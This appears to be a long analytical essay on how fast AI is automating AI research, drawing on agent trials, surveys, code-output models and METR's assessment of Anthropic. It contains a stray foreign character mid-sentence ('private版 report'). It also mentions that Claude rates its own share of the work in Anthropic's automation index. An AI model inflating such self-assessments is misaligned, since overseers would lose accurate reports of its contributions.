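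Easy checking also helps the company that trains the model, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that current techniques probably work best in areas like coding and mathematics, where formal verification can apply. Greenblatt says he hadn't properly allowed for both benefits, and he seems to think the agent's ability to check its work as it goes matters more. Some tasks are easy for a company to score during training but hard for the agent to check while it works. He thinks AI performs on these much more as it does on hard-to-check tasks than as it does on easily checked software.

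Anthropic has a test that fits the loop almost perfectly. The model has to make the training code for a small language model run as fast as possible on an ordinary processor, so timing the code is enough to score each attempt. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in *Automating AI Research* that Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times as fast in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

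### Greenblatt's own trials

Greenblatt's agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work on two software projects that would take 3 to 30 person-years. On one project, the agents beat or nearly beat a closed-source program in some respects, but their version had bugs and missing features. Their result on the other looked impressive but seemed mostly worse than the best comparable open-source project.

Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance for the agents about goals, measures and tools, and some of this guidance was reusable. He also reminded them of their priorities and prompted them to continue when they stopped too early. He thinks 15 minutes of advice per day of running would have improved the results a lot, because the agents made mistakes that were obvious even to someone who hardly knew the project.

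The agents made little more than a week's progress at best on the AI research task. That task was also easy to check, so the lack of a check can't explain why they did so much worse on it. They mainly struggled to find a worthwhile idea, but they also used their computing power poorly and spent a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish.

These trials are informative but hard for anyone else to verify. Greenblatt chose the tasks, kept most of their details private and himself estimated how much human work the results were equivalent to. But he ran the trials several times with different prompts and settings, and says the results were surprisingly similar.

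Forecasts depend heavily on how much AI research resembles the software projects. Greenblatt's answer is "not that much". Agents can write a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification and compare it with a slow version that is known to work. They can also build internal tools, and test prompts and scaffolds if a cheap benchmark exists. But checking the efficiency of a full-scale training run is expensive. He is unsure about building reinforcement learning environments, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is good and unclear how much harm a bad one does.

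He therefore expects a moderate speed-up from such tasks, after which companies would have to wait for other parts of the work. He says he isn't confident about this, because companies may find ways to turn more of their research into such tasks.

### Research taste

When tests take little time and compute, an agent can make up for poor ideas by trying many of them. Suppose one idea in twenty would improve a model. An agent that tests 100 ideas at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. If each test needs a large training run and the company can afford only three, the agent's chance falls to 14%. A researcher who chooses well enough that half of her ideas work would have an 88% chance with the same three runs.

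Her advantage is research taste. Greenblatt uses "taste" and "judgment" more broadly to mean good instincts and sensible decisions in cases that aren't straightforward. He argues that AI would need research taste at least as good as that of the best human experts to get more out of expensive experiments than they do. In April 2026 he thought that was at least several years away at the current rate of progress.

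Greenblatt has a tentative explanation for why taste improves more slowly than other skills. A model can learn taste through reinforcement learning in a particular field, but that taste doesn't seem to transfer well to other fields. Where companies can't do much of this training, taste has to come mostly from pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Greenblatt thinks pre-training is advancing perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI overall. But he also thinks it might advance unusually fast in 2026, in which case taste could improve quickly too.

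His agents' poor taste was the biggest obstacle when he tried to automate small safety research projects. On relatively simple projects, they could do pieces of work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, but they sometimes made bad choices or thought a result was good when it wasn't. He often compensated by having them do the project much more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work. A company can't easily do this when every experiment is expensive.

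Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts on TasteVal, but that does not necessarily contradict this, because the tasks give fast feedback and the model could learn from many experiments. It might choose experiments less well if it could run only three.

OpenAI's staff also think they are still ahead of AI on taste. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026) reports that staff credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, pre-training researchers had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had found key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Post-training and safety-monitoring researchers still credited people with every idea. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep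 their lead for long.

Clark doubts that AI needs much creativity to automate its own development. He says researchers mostly take a working system, enlarge part of it, see what breaks and fix it. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, are rare. He therefore thinks that even fairly uncreative AI could improve itself, though more slowly. He gives an over 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028, more than twice Greenblatt's figure for full automation.

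Greenblatt agrees with part of this. He thinks that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and that very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up a lot. But people would still have to supply ideas and some of the judgement. Weak taste is therefore stronger evidence against full automation by 2028 than against a large speed-up by then.

### Two unpublished papers

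Most tests of AI's ability to do research use automatically scored tasks, which leave out deciding what to study and recognising when an approach has failed. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but reviewing is very inconsistent. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

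In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried another method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers, but not the papers themselves. Researchers had submitted both papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. Members of each paper's team, who had already spent months on the question, then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing for a top conference.

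One paper was about the personas of language models and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives out-of-distribution inputs. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, a $3,000 inference budget, and separate credits for experiments. It could use the open web and delegate work to copies of itself.

On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 and the other paper a 1, both clear rejections. They thought the experiments were poorly motivated and the writing very hard to follow. The agent working on the data problem tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".

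But the agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable version of the papers. The reviewers also noticed that the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own.

The agents chose poorly when deciding what to do next. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents began with their most ambitious ideas, dropped them after small and weak experiments, and never fundamentally changed course after the first ten hours. They also spent less than half of the money for running the model. The original researchers had months, so a longer deadline might have helped, but the agents didn't make good use of the six days they had.

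Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. Their median probability of at least a "weak accept" was 30%, so the rejections should hardly change a forecast based on the same beliefs. The agents' engineering was more surprising, since nine of the eleven who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

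The agents could also ask AI reviewers for comments. One reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision and found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without rethinking the research.

If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, companies could use their scores for reinforcement learning, and research would become much more like the easily checked software tasks. These two papers can't show that AI reviewers are that reliable, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. METR's November 2026 tests give some reason for doubt. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

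Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so a poor scaffold for Claude probably doesn't explain them all. They don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on such open-ended research, though it may be fairly little if Clark is right.

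### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has published figures on how often agents succeed at the tasks its staff give them. In September 2026, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

That definition includes a lot of human direction. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning was a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose which ideas and results to pursue.

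OpenAI updated its figures in November, this time counting the tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates also varied widely by type of work. The Russian technology site iXBT reports the rates for technical questions and for building environments, which OpenAI's summary leaves out (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

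| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The two lowest rates fit Greenblatt's account fairly well. He doubted whether agents could easily check training environments. Code for serving models may pass every small test and still run badly on thousands of chips, and testing at that scale is expensive.

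Other rates fit this pattern less well. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure, even though good writing is much harder to score automatically than working code. Communication tasks may be shorter, or staff may be easier to satisfy with a summary than with software, so these rates can't show how much of the difference comes from how easily the work can be checked.

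### Naam's sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses company data to argue that benchmark trends give a badly misleading picture of AI research. He combines OpenAI's figures from September and November with a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon. Only OpenAI's figures show a trend, because they cover several months and Google's chart covers one period.

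From these figures, Naam estimates that AI completes 80% of tasks that are about nine minutes long at Google and about 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate would be shorter if he had not raised the success rates to allow for unclear instructions, tasks that nobody could have solved and faults in the agents' tools.

Naam then compares these horizons with those the benchmarks imply. Among the models METR has tested, each gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has come with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Forecasters can use that rule to estimate a horizon for a model METR hasn't measured. Naam finds that such estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times too long for Google's, which implies that the estimates were roughly nine and six hours. He writes that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths more than 100-fold.

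Naam thinks the mistake begins with how people build benchmarks. A benchmark needs tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, so it leaves out much of what makes ordinary work messy. Lee's examples are that tasks are often connected to other tasks, that their goals change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did them well.

METR's time horizons, the ECI and RE-Bench all show exponential growth, but all three depend largely on tasks with automatic scoring, so their agreement is weak evidence about work that lacks it. This weakens a common defence of the trends, which cites that agreement. When a critic made this defence, Richard Hanania answered with a chart of Naam's in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*.

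A fixed gap between benchmarks and real work would only delay a forecast. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the delay would be about 20 months if horizons double every four months. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trends.

That claim depends heavily on the choice of 80%. One can show this by drawing METR's type of curve through the two rates for March and the two for October. The calculation below uses task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

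| Horizon without help | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as the benchmark trends, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. This happened because success on the longer tasks rose by a larger factor, which flattened the curve. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is probably a coincidence, since he adjusted the success rates first.

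The 80% horizons in this calculation are also very uncertain, because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data, which take two hours. If agents had succeeded on 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. Such a small difference shouldn't decide a forecast, but the forecast depends heavily on the growth rate. Going from 16 minutes to a working month would take about three years if the horizon doubled every four months, and almost fifteen years if it doubled every nineteen months.

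### Other explanations for the gap

METR's human times come from people who don't know the code. Naam accepts that an expert could be as much as ten times faster, but says this isn't enough to explain a factor of 33 or 41. However, it could explain most of the gap if the companies' estimates assume staff who know the work well. Dividing by ten leaves factors of 3.3 and 4.1, not far from Greenblatt's two or three. ErnestScribbler finds that METR's horizons are much less robust than their doubling times, which is another reason to be cautious about comparing levels.

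If researchers delegate harder tasks as models improve, the overall success rate could hide the progress. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones, and four-fifths of their tasks are routine. Their overall success rate is 50%. A better model then succeeds on 80% of routine tasks and 30% of hard ones, and researchers respond by giving it more hard tasks, so that only two-fifths of its tasks are routine. The overall rate is still 50%, even though the model is better at both kinds of task.

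Delegation can also make progress look faster than it is, if researchers learn which tasks suit the agents and keep the rest for themselves. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that this may explain part of the rise in success rates. In the September figures, OpenAI described a shift towards longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to hide progress. But those figures also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well include much of the research that is hardest to judge, so the true success rate on all delegated tasks could be lower.

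Human habits also affect the results, since some researchers may step in before an agent has had time to fix its own mistake, and others may leave something that everyone in the office knows out of their instructions. Naam adjusts for unclear instructions, but he has to guess how many failures they caused. A measure of unaided work also excludes the six hours of work done by an agent that needs ten minutes of help. This is one way Naam's short horizons could be compatible with METR's finding, which he cites, that AI probably caused most of a large acceleration at Anthropic.

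People may also underuse a new ability while they learn how to use it. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why AI with hour-long horizons hasn't automated more of the tasks that take people less than an hour, such as writing emails, but that limits on AI's abilities matter more. Underuse is a particularly weak explanation at OpenAI, where more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once at peak times by mid-October, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

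Poor use of the models is a better explanation than too little use. Greenblatt found that basic scaffolds weren't enough for very large software projects and that better ones helped considerably. OpenAI's researchers might get more from the same models by having agents write tests first, or by breaking a project into pieces that are easier to check. If so, Naam's horizons partly reflect how staff organise their work, and could rise quickly without a better model. These methods wouldn't help much with research where nobody can tell whether a piece is right until the whole project is finished.

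Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the gap is not widening. He points to METR's finding that agents do worse on messy tasks but improve on them at a similar rate, and concludes that AI is on track to handle messy work later. But he acknowledges that none of METR's tasks were as messy as original research. OpenAI's data do include real research, but whether they show a widening gap depends on whether the success threshold is 50% or 80%.

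## How much AI is speeding up AI research

An AI agent that fails at most research tasks can still save researchers a lot of time on the rest. Uplift measures this help as the factor by which AI multiplies its users' output. Estimates for technical workers range from a slowdown of about 20% in early 2025 to a twelvefold uplift in October 2026. Some of that range comes from better models, and the rest from differences in how people measure uplift and what they count as output.

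### Trials with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. Chance decided whether they could use AI on each task, so differences between easy and hard tasks would tend to even out. The developers believed that AI had reduced the time they needed by about 20%, but it had increased it by about 20%.

Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with AI tools. The trial also used early-2025 models, so it is weak evidence about uplift at an AI company in late 2026. The gap of 40 percentage points between participants' estimates and the measured effect matters more, because much of the later evidence comes from people's own estimates.

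METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. Developers described each task they planned to do, were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI for it, and recorded how long it took (METR, 2026). But more and more developers were using agents, which made productivity on single tasks harder to measure. Kwa writes that developers' preference for working with AI eventually ruled out this kind of trial.

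Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI would cut seven of them to 54 minutes each and the other three to ten minutes each, making her 1.47 times as fast across the whole list. She doesn't want to risk having to do those three by hand, so she leaves them out of the trial. On the remaining seven, AI makes her only 1.11 times as fast. The trial would understate the speedup even more if the developers who gain most from AI refused to take part. A trial like this can therefore show a small speedup even when the real one is large.

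### What workers report

Surveys can ask about AI's effect on work without requiring anyone to stop using it. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. They estimated how long their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and, separately, how much more useful work they produced with it (value). One question asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

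The median gain was a factor of 3 in speed but only 1.4 to 2 in value, depending on the question. METR had expected a gap like this, because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher's main project might take 40 hours by hand and 20 with AI. She spends the 20 hours she saves on dashboards and other tools that would have taken 80 hours by hand. She does 120 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, so her gain in speed is a factor of 3. But if the tools are only as useful as 20 hours of her ordinary work, her gain in value is 60 / 40, or 1.5. The gain in value is closer than the gain in speed to what a forecaster needs to know.

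The respondents thought their gain in value had been 1.3x a year before the survey and expected it to be 2.5x a year after. METR gives several reasons to doubt these figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff, who know how far the developers in the 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their work, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results for two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

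Anthropic's staff have given higher numbers. The company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that they said they could fully hand over up to 20% of their work to Claude, mainly tedious tasks. About 27% of the work they did with Claude was tasks they would not otherwise have done, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*, and such tasks raise speed more than value.

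By March 2026, the median self-reported gain in output at Anthropic was fourfold. In October, staff put the gain from the company's most capable internal model at about twelvefold. The Indian Express says this was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the October figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions. METR treated that figure as very weak evidence.

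The factor by which staff exaggerate uplift has probably grown, so the rise in their estimates from 4 to 12 does not show that uplift tripled. As AI gets better, people can use it for more work that they would never have done by hand, and that work widens the gap between speed and value.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. After its own survey, METR recommended that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers how much value staff are adding, since they may judge this better than the staff do.

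### Eight times as much code

Another approach is to infer the speedup from how much people produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa estimated what this implied for its researchers' output, using his own assumptions, which others at METR disagree with.

Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. In the simplest version of his model,

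U = M^β

where U is the researcher's uplift, M is the factor by which code output has grown, and β is the share of time that went on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8, even if AI helps with nothing except code.

This version assumes a particular answer to how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Code and other work might be more like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other, or more like butter and margarine. Kwa's general formula allows for both:

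U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Here g is how many times more code researchers produce per hour of coding than before, and σ is how easily code can replace other work. Outsiders know neither value, but the eightfold rise in code limits the possible combinations. If σ is low, researchers shift time away from coding as it gets faster, so g must be very large to account for the rise. If σ is high, they spend more time coding, so a smaller g is enough.

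| How easily code replaces other work (σ) | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift in the last column hardly changes. Kwa calls this a coincidence of the number 8, because σ has almost no effect on the uplift when M is near e² (about 7.4).

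β makes a much bigger difference. Kwa set it at 0.5 because most people he asked found that reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9, and if they spent 70%, it gives 4.3.

The more serious doubts are about the code itself. AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. If AI has lengthened Anthropic's code by that central estimate, real output has grown by a factor of only 4.4. With that lower figure, a version of Kwa's model in which AI helps less with the most important code gives an uplift of between 1.84 and 2.08.

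Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise in code output per person. Output was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. Over the next two quarters it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level. He doesn't think the newer models write much longer code than their predecessors, so the later increase probably reflects more work being done.

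Researchers may also write code that contributes little to research. At METR, people have used AI to diagram how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a whole statistical analysis for a single check. Kwa's model assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that best serves research, but some may write more code simply because it has become fun.

This assumption matters a lot if code and other work are useful only in matched amounts, like left and right shoes. Kwa dismisses that case because code output could then at most double, however fast coding became. A reader of Kwa's post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that this limit assumes nobody writes wasted code. With enough waste, code output could rise eightfold while research output at most doubled. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5.

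### Why faster researchers are not the same as faster progress

Suppose half of a researcher's work is coding and AI makes coding ten times as fast. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 hours of other work and 5 hours of coding, so her output rises by a factor of 100 / 55, or 1.8. Even if coding took no time, her output would only double. Kwa's simple formula would give 3.2 for the same speed-up, because it includes the gain from writing more code when coding is faster, for instance to test extra variants.

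To allow for the computing power that experiments need, Kwa uses a rough rule from Greenblatt:

speed of research = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, a labour uplift of 1.8 makes research 1.4 times as fast. An uplift of 2.8, which is Kwa's estimate, would make it almost 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take an uplift of 3.5. Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress could therefore be true even if its researchers were more than twice as productive.

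Faster research may not speed up progress by the same factor either, because improvements keep getting harder to find. Computing power has been tripling every year. By Greenblatt's rule, each tripling adds as much as making research 1.64 times as fast, and companies have needed such growth just to keep progress fairly steady. A one-off 1.4-fold speed-up is worth about eight months of that growth. It would speed up progress temporarily, but uplift would have to keep rising to sustain the faster pace.

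### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, tried to measure the pace of progress itself. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. They saw:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
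- how much computing power went into training, by area
- how efficiently the company trained and ran its models
- headcounts, amounts of code and spending on agents
- internal surveys, analyses and forecasts.

They also interviewed about 15 staff members. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa.

METR had reasons to expect no great change. Improvements were getting harder to find, and progress depended so heavily on growth in computing power that a clear acceleration would need a remarkable increase in something else. After seeing the data, most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though some disagreed. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure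 were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models are an important part of this result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed. Anthropic's figures from the spring fit that reading. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend that rises about 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. The weaker Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the trend.

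METR was able to add to its data three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. It dated each model by when most Anthropic employees got access to it. With these models included, a lasting change in the trend looks more likely than a single jump. A forecaster who follows only public releases would therefore have learned of the acceleration months late.

### How firm is the factor of 1.9?

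The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa points out, it leaves out the choice of which models to include. It also leaves out METR's assumption about task difficulty. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Difficulty matters so much because the points on a capabilities index have no natural size. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 130. Progress was twice as fast in the second year as in the first. But the same passes and failures could give the third model a different score, depending on how much harder the hardest tasks are than the others. If that gap is smaller than the index implies, the third model might score only 121, and progress in the second year would be 1.1 times as fast as in the first. If the gap is larger,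 the model might score 139, and progress would be 2.9 times as fast.

The benchmarks are also nearly saturated, so scores are less certain for the newest models, which count most towards the estimate.

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offers for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the 1.9 overstates how much the company's pace has changed, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

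Another reason to be careful about the earlier rate is that progress may have sped up. Epoch AI tested four measures for a speedup and found strong evidence of one on three, including the ECI. The best fit had separate trends for older models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as older models.

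Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so METR's baseline period combines about eleven months of models without reasoning and eight months of models with it. If progress doubled in February 2025 and hasn't sped up since, the average pace over the baseline period would be (11 × 1 + 8 × 2) / 19, or 1.42 times the original pace. Progress after October 2025, still at twice the original pace, would then be about 1.4 times as fast as the baseline. This could account for part of the 1.9, though it wouldn't explain why the newest unreleased models are so strong.

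METR says that Anthropic's growth in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow, and that AECI may exaggerate the improvement because most of its tasks are easy to check. But some growth rates have recently risen further, and AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact.

Revenue might be a sign of that impact. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, compared with a longer-term trend of about ten times a year. But Anthropic was taking customers from OpenAI, so its revenue could grow that fast even if the industry as a whole didn't speed up.

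### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Something other than AI could have caused the acceleration, such as faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for training. Computing power was already growing before October 2025, so the earlier rate of progress already includes the effect of its usual growth, and only faster growth could explain the acceleration. METR saw the company's training figures and is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

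Other explanations are harder to exclude. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. By October 2026, it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, on that estimate Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR calls the estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

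The guess fits Kwa's estimate rather well. If AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast, Greenblatt's rule implies a labour uplift of 2.9, close to the 2.8 Kwa inferred from merged code. The match is partly luck, because Kwa's figure is for the second quarter and depends on his choice of β. The Slack polls don't fit, because a true twelvefold uplift in research labour would make research 3.9 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range.

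Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by helping people. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more ideas. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw early signs that it soon could.

METR found no major limit in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next twelve months. A forecaster shouldn't rely heavily on this, because METR changed its mind about the possible limits several times as it received more detail and says it isn't confident in its current view.

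### Evidence that readers cannot check

Anthropic's redactions removed most of the best evidence from the public version of METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. According to Bot Mutiny, METR couldn't describe some key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of its forecasts and of possible limits on progress. METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

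Readers can check the logic of the AECI estimate but not how METR got from several conflicting indicators to a factor of two or to 80%, so they have only METR's opinion to go on. How much weight that opinion deserves depends on how much more likely METR would be to reach it if Anthropic's pace had doubled than if it had risen by only 20% or 30%.

METR's opinion deserves considerable weight for several reasons. The acceleration contradicted its staff's expectations. METR kept control of its conclusions and took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

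The redacted evidence may not be stronger than what METR published. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to make, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. If those researchers are unsure what the evidence means, a forecaster who hasn't seen it has little reason to treat it as decisive.

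Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

Anthropic's published estimates had been lower than METR's, so they don't support the suspicion that it wanted to look fast. One might suspect this because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes.

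### Anthropic's own estimates

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. METR read a private version that was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was a speedup of just below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2x. METR calculated from figures in the private版 report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x.

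Later documents gave different numbers. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

The exact speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's risk report still rated the danger from automated research as "low", but with less conviction than before because models had saturated its best tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models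 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Whether Anthropic has passed a threshold of 2 may depend on whether it counts the whole acceleration or only AI's share. In April, it spoke of a sustained doubling attributable to AI. If the pace has exactly doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it by a factor of 1.8, which is below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of the report and the policy, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

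Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the figures partly depend on how accurately Claude rates its own role.

If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time and people did the other 74% at their old speed, output would rise by a factor of only 1 / 0.74, or 1.35. In practice, people still have to supervise Claude's work, but they also get help with the other 74%. The index can therefore be compatible with both a larger total uplift and METR's finding that AI mostly assists people.

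Naam's objection to benchmark trends also applies to AECI, so faster growth in scores needn't mean that AI is getting better at research at the same rate. But an agent that succeeds only half the time can still speed up research a lot, because people can check its work and take over when it fails. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its pace with agents that are still too unreliable to replace its researchers.

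## Models that turn the evidence into a date

To get a date from a time horizon or an estimate of uplift, a forecaster has to decide what value of the measure corresponds to the milestone and how quickly AI will reach that value. The AI Futures Project publishes its formulas and its guesses for both, so other people have been able to find mistakes in them. Its forecasts relied mainly on time horizons and RE-Bench in April 2025, and most heavily on uplift by August 2026.

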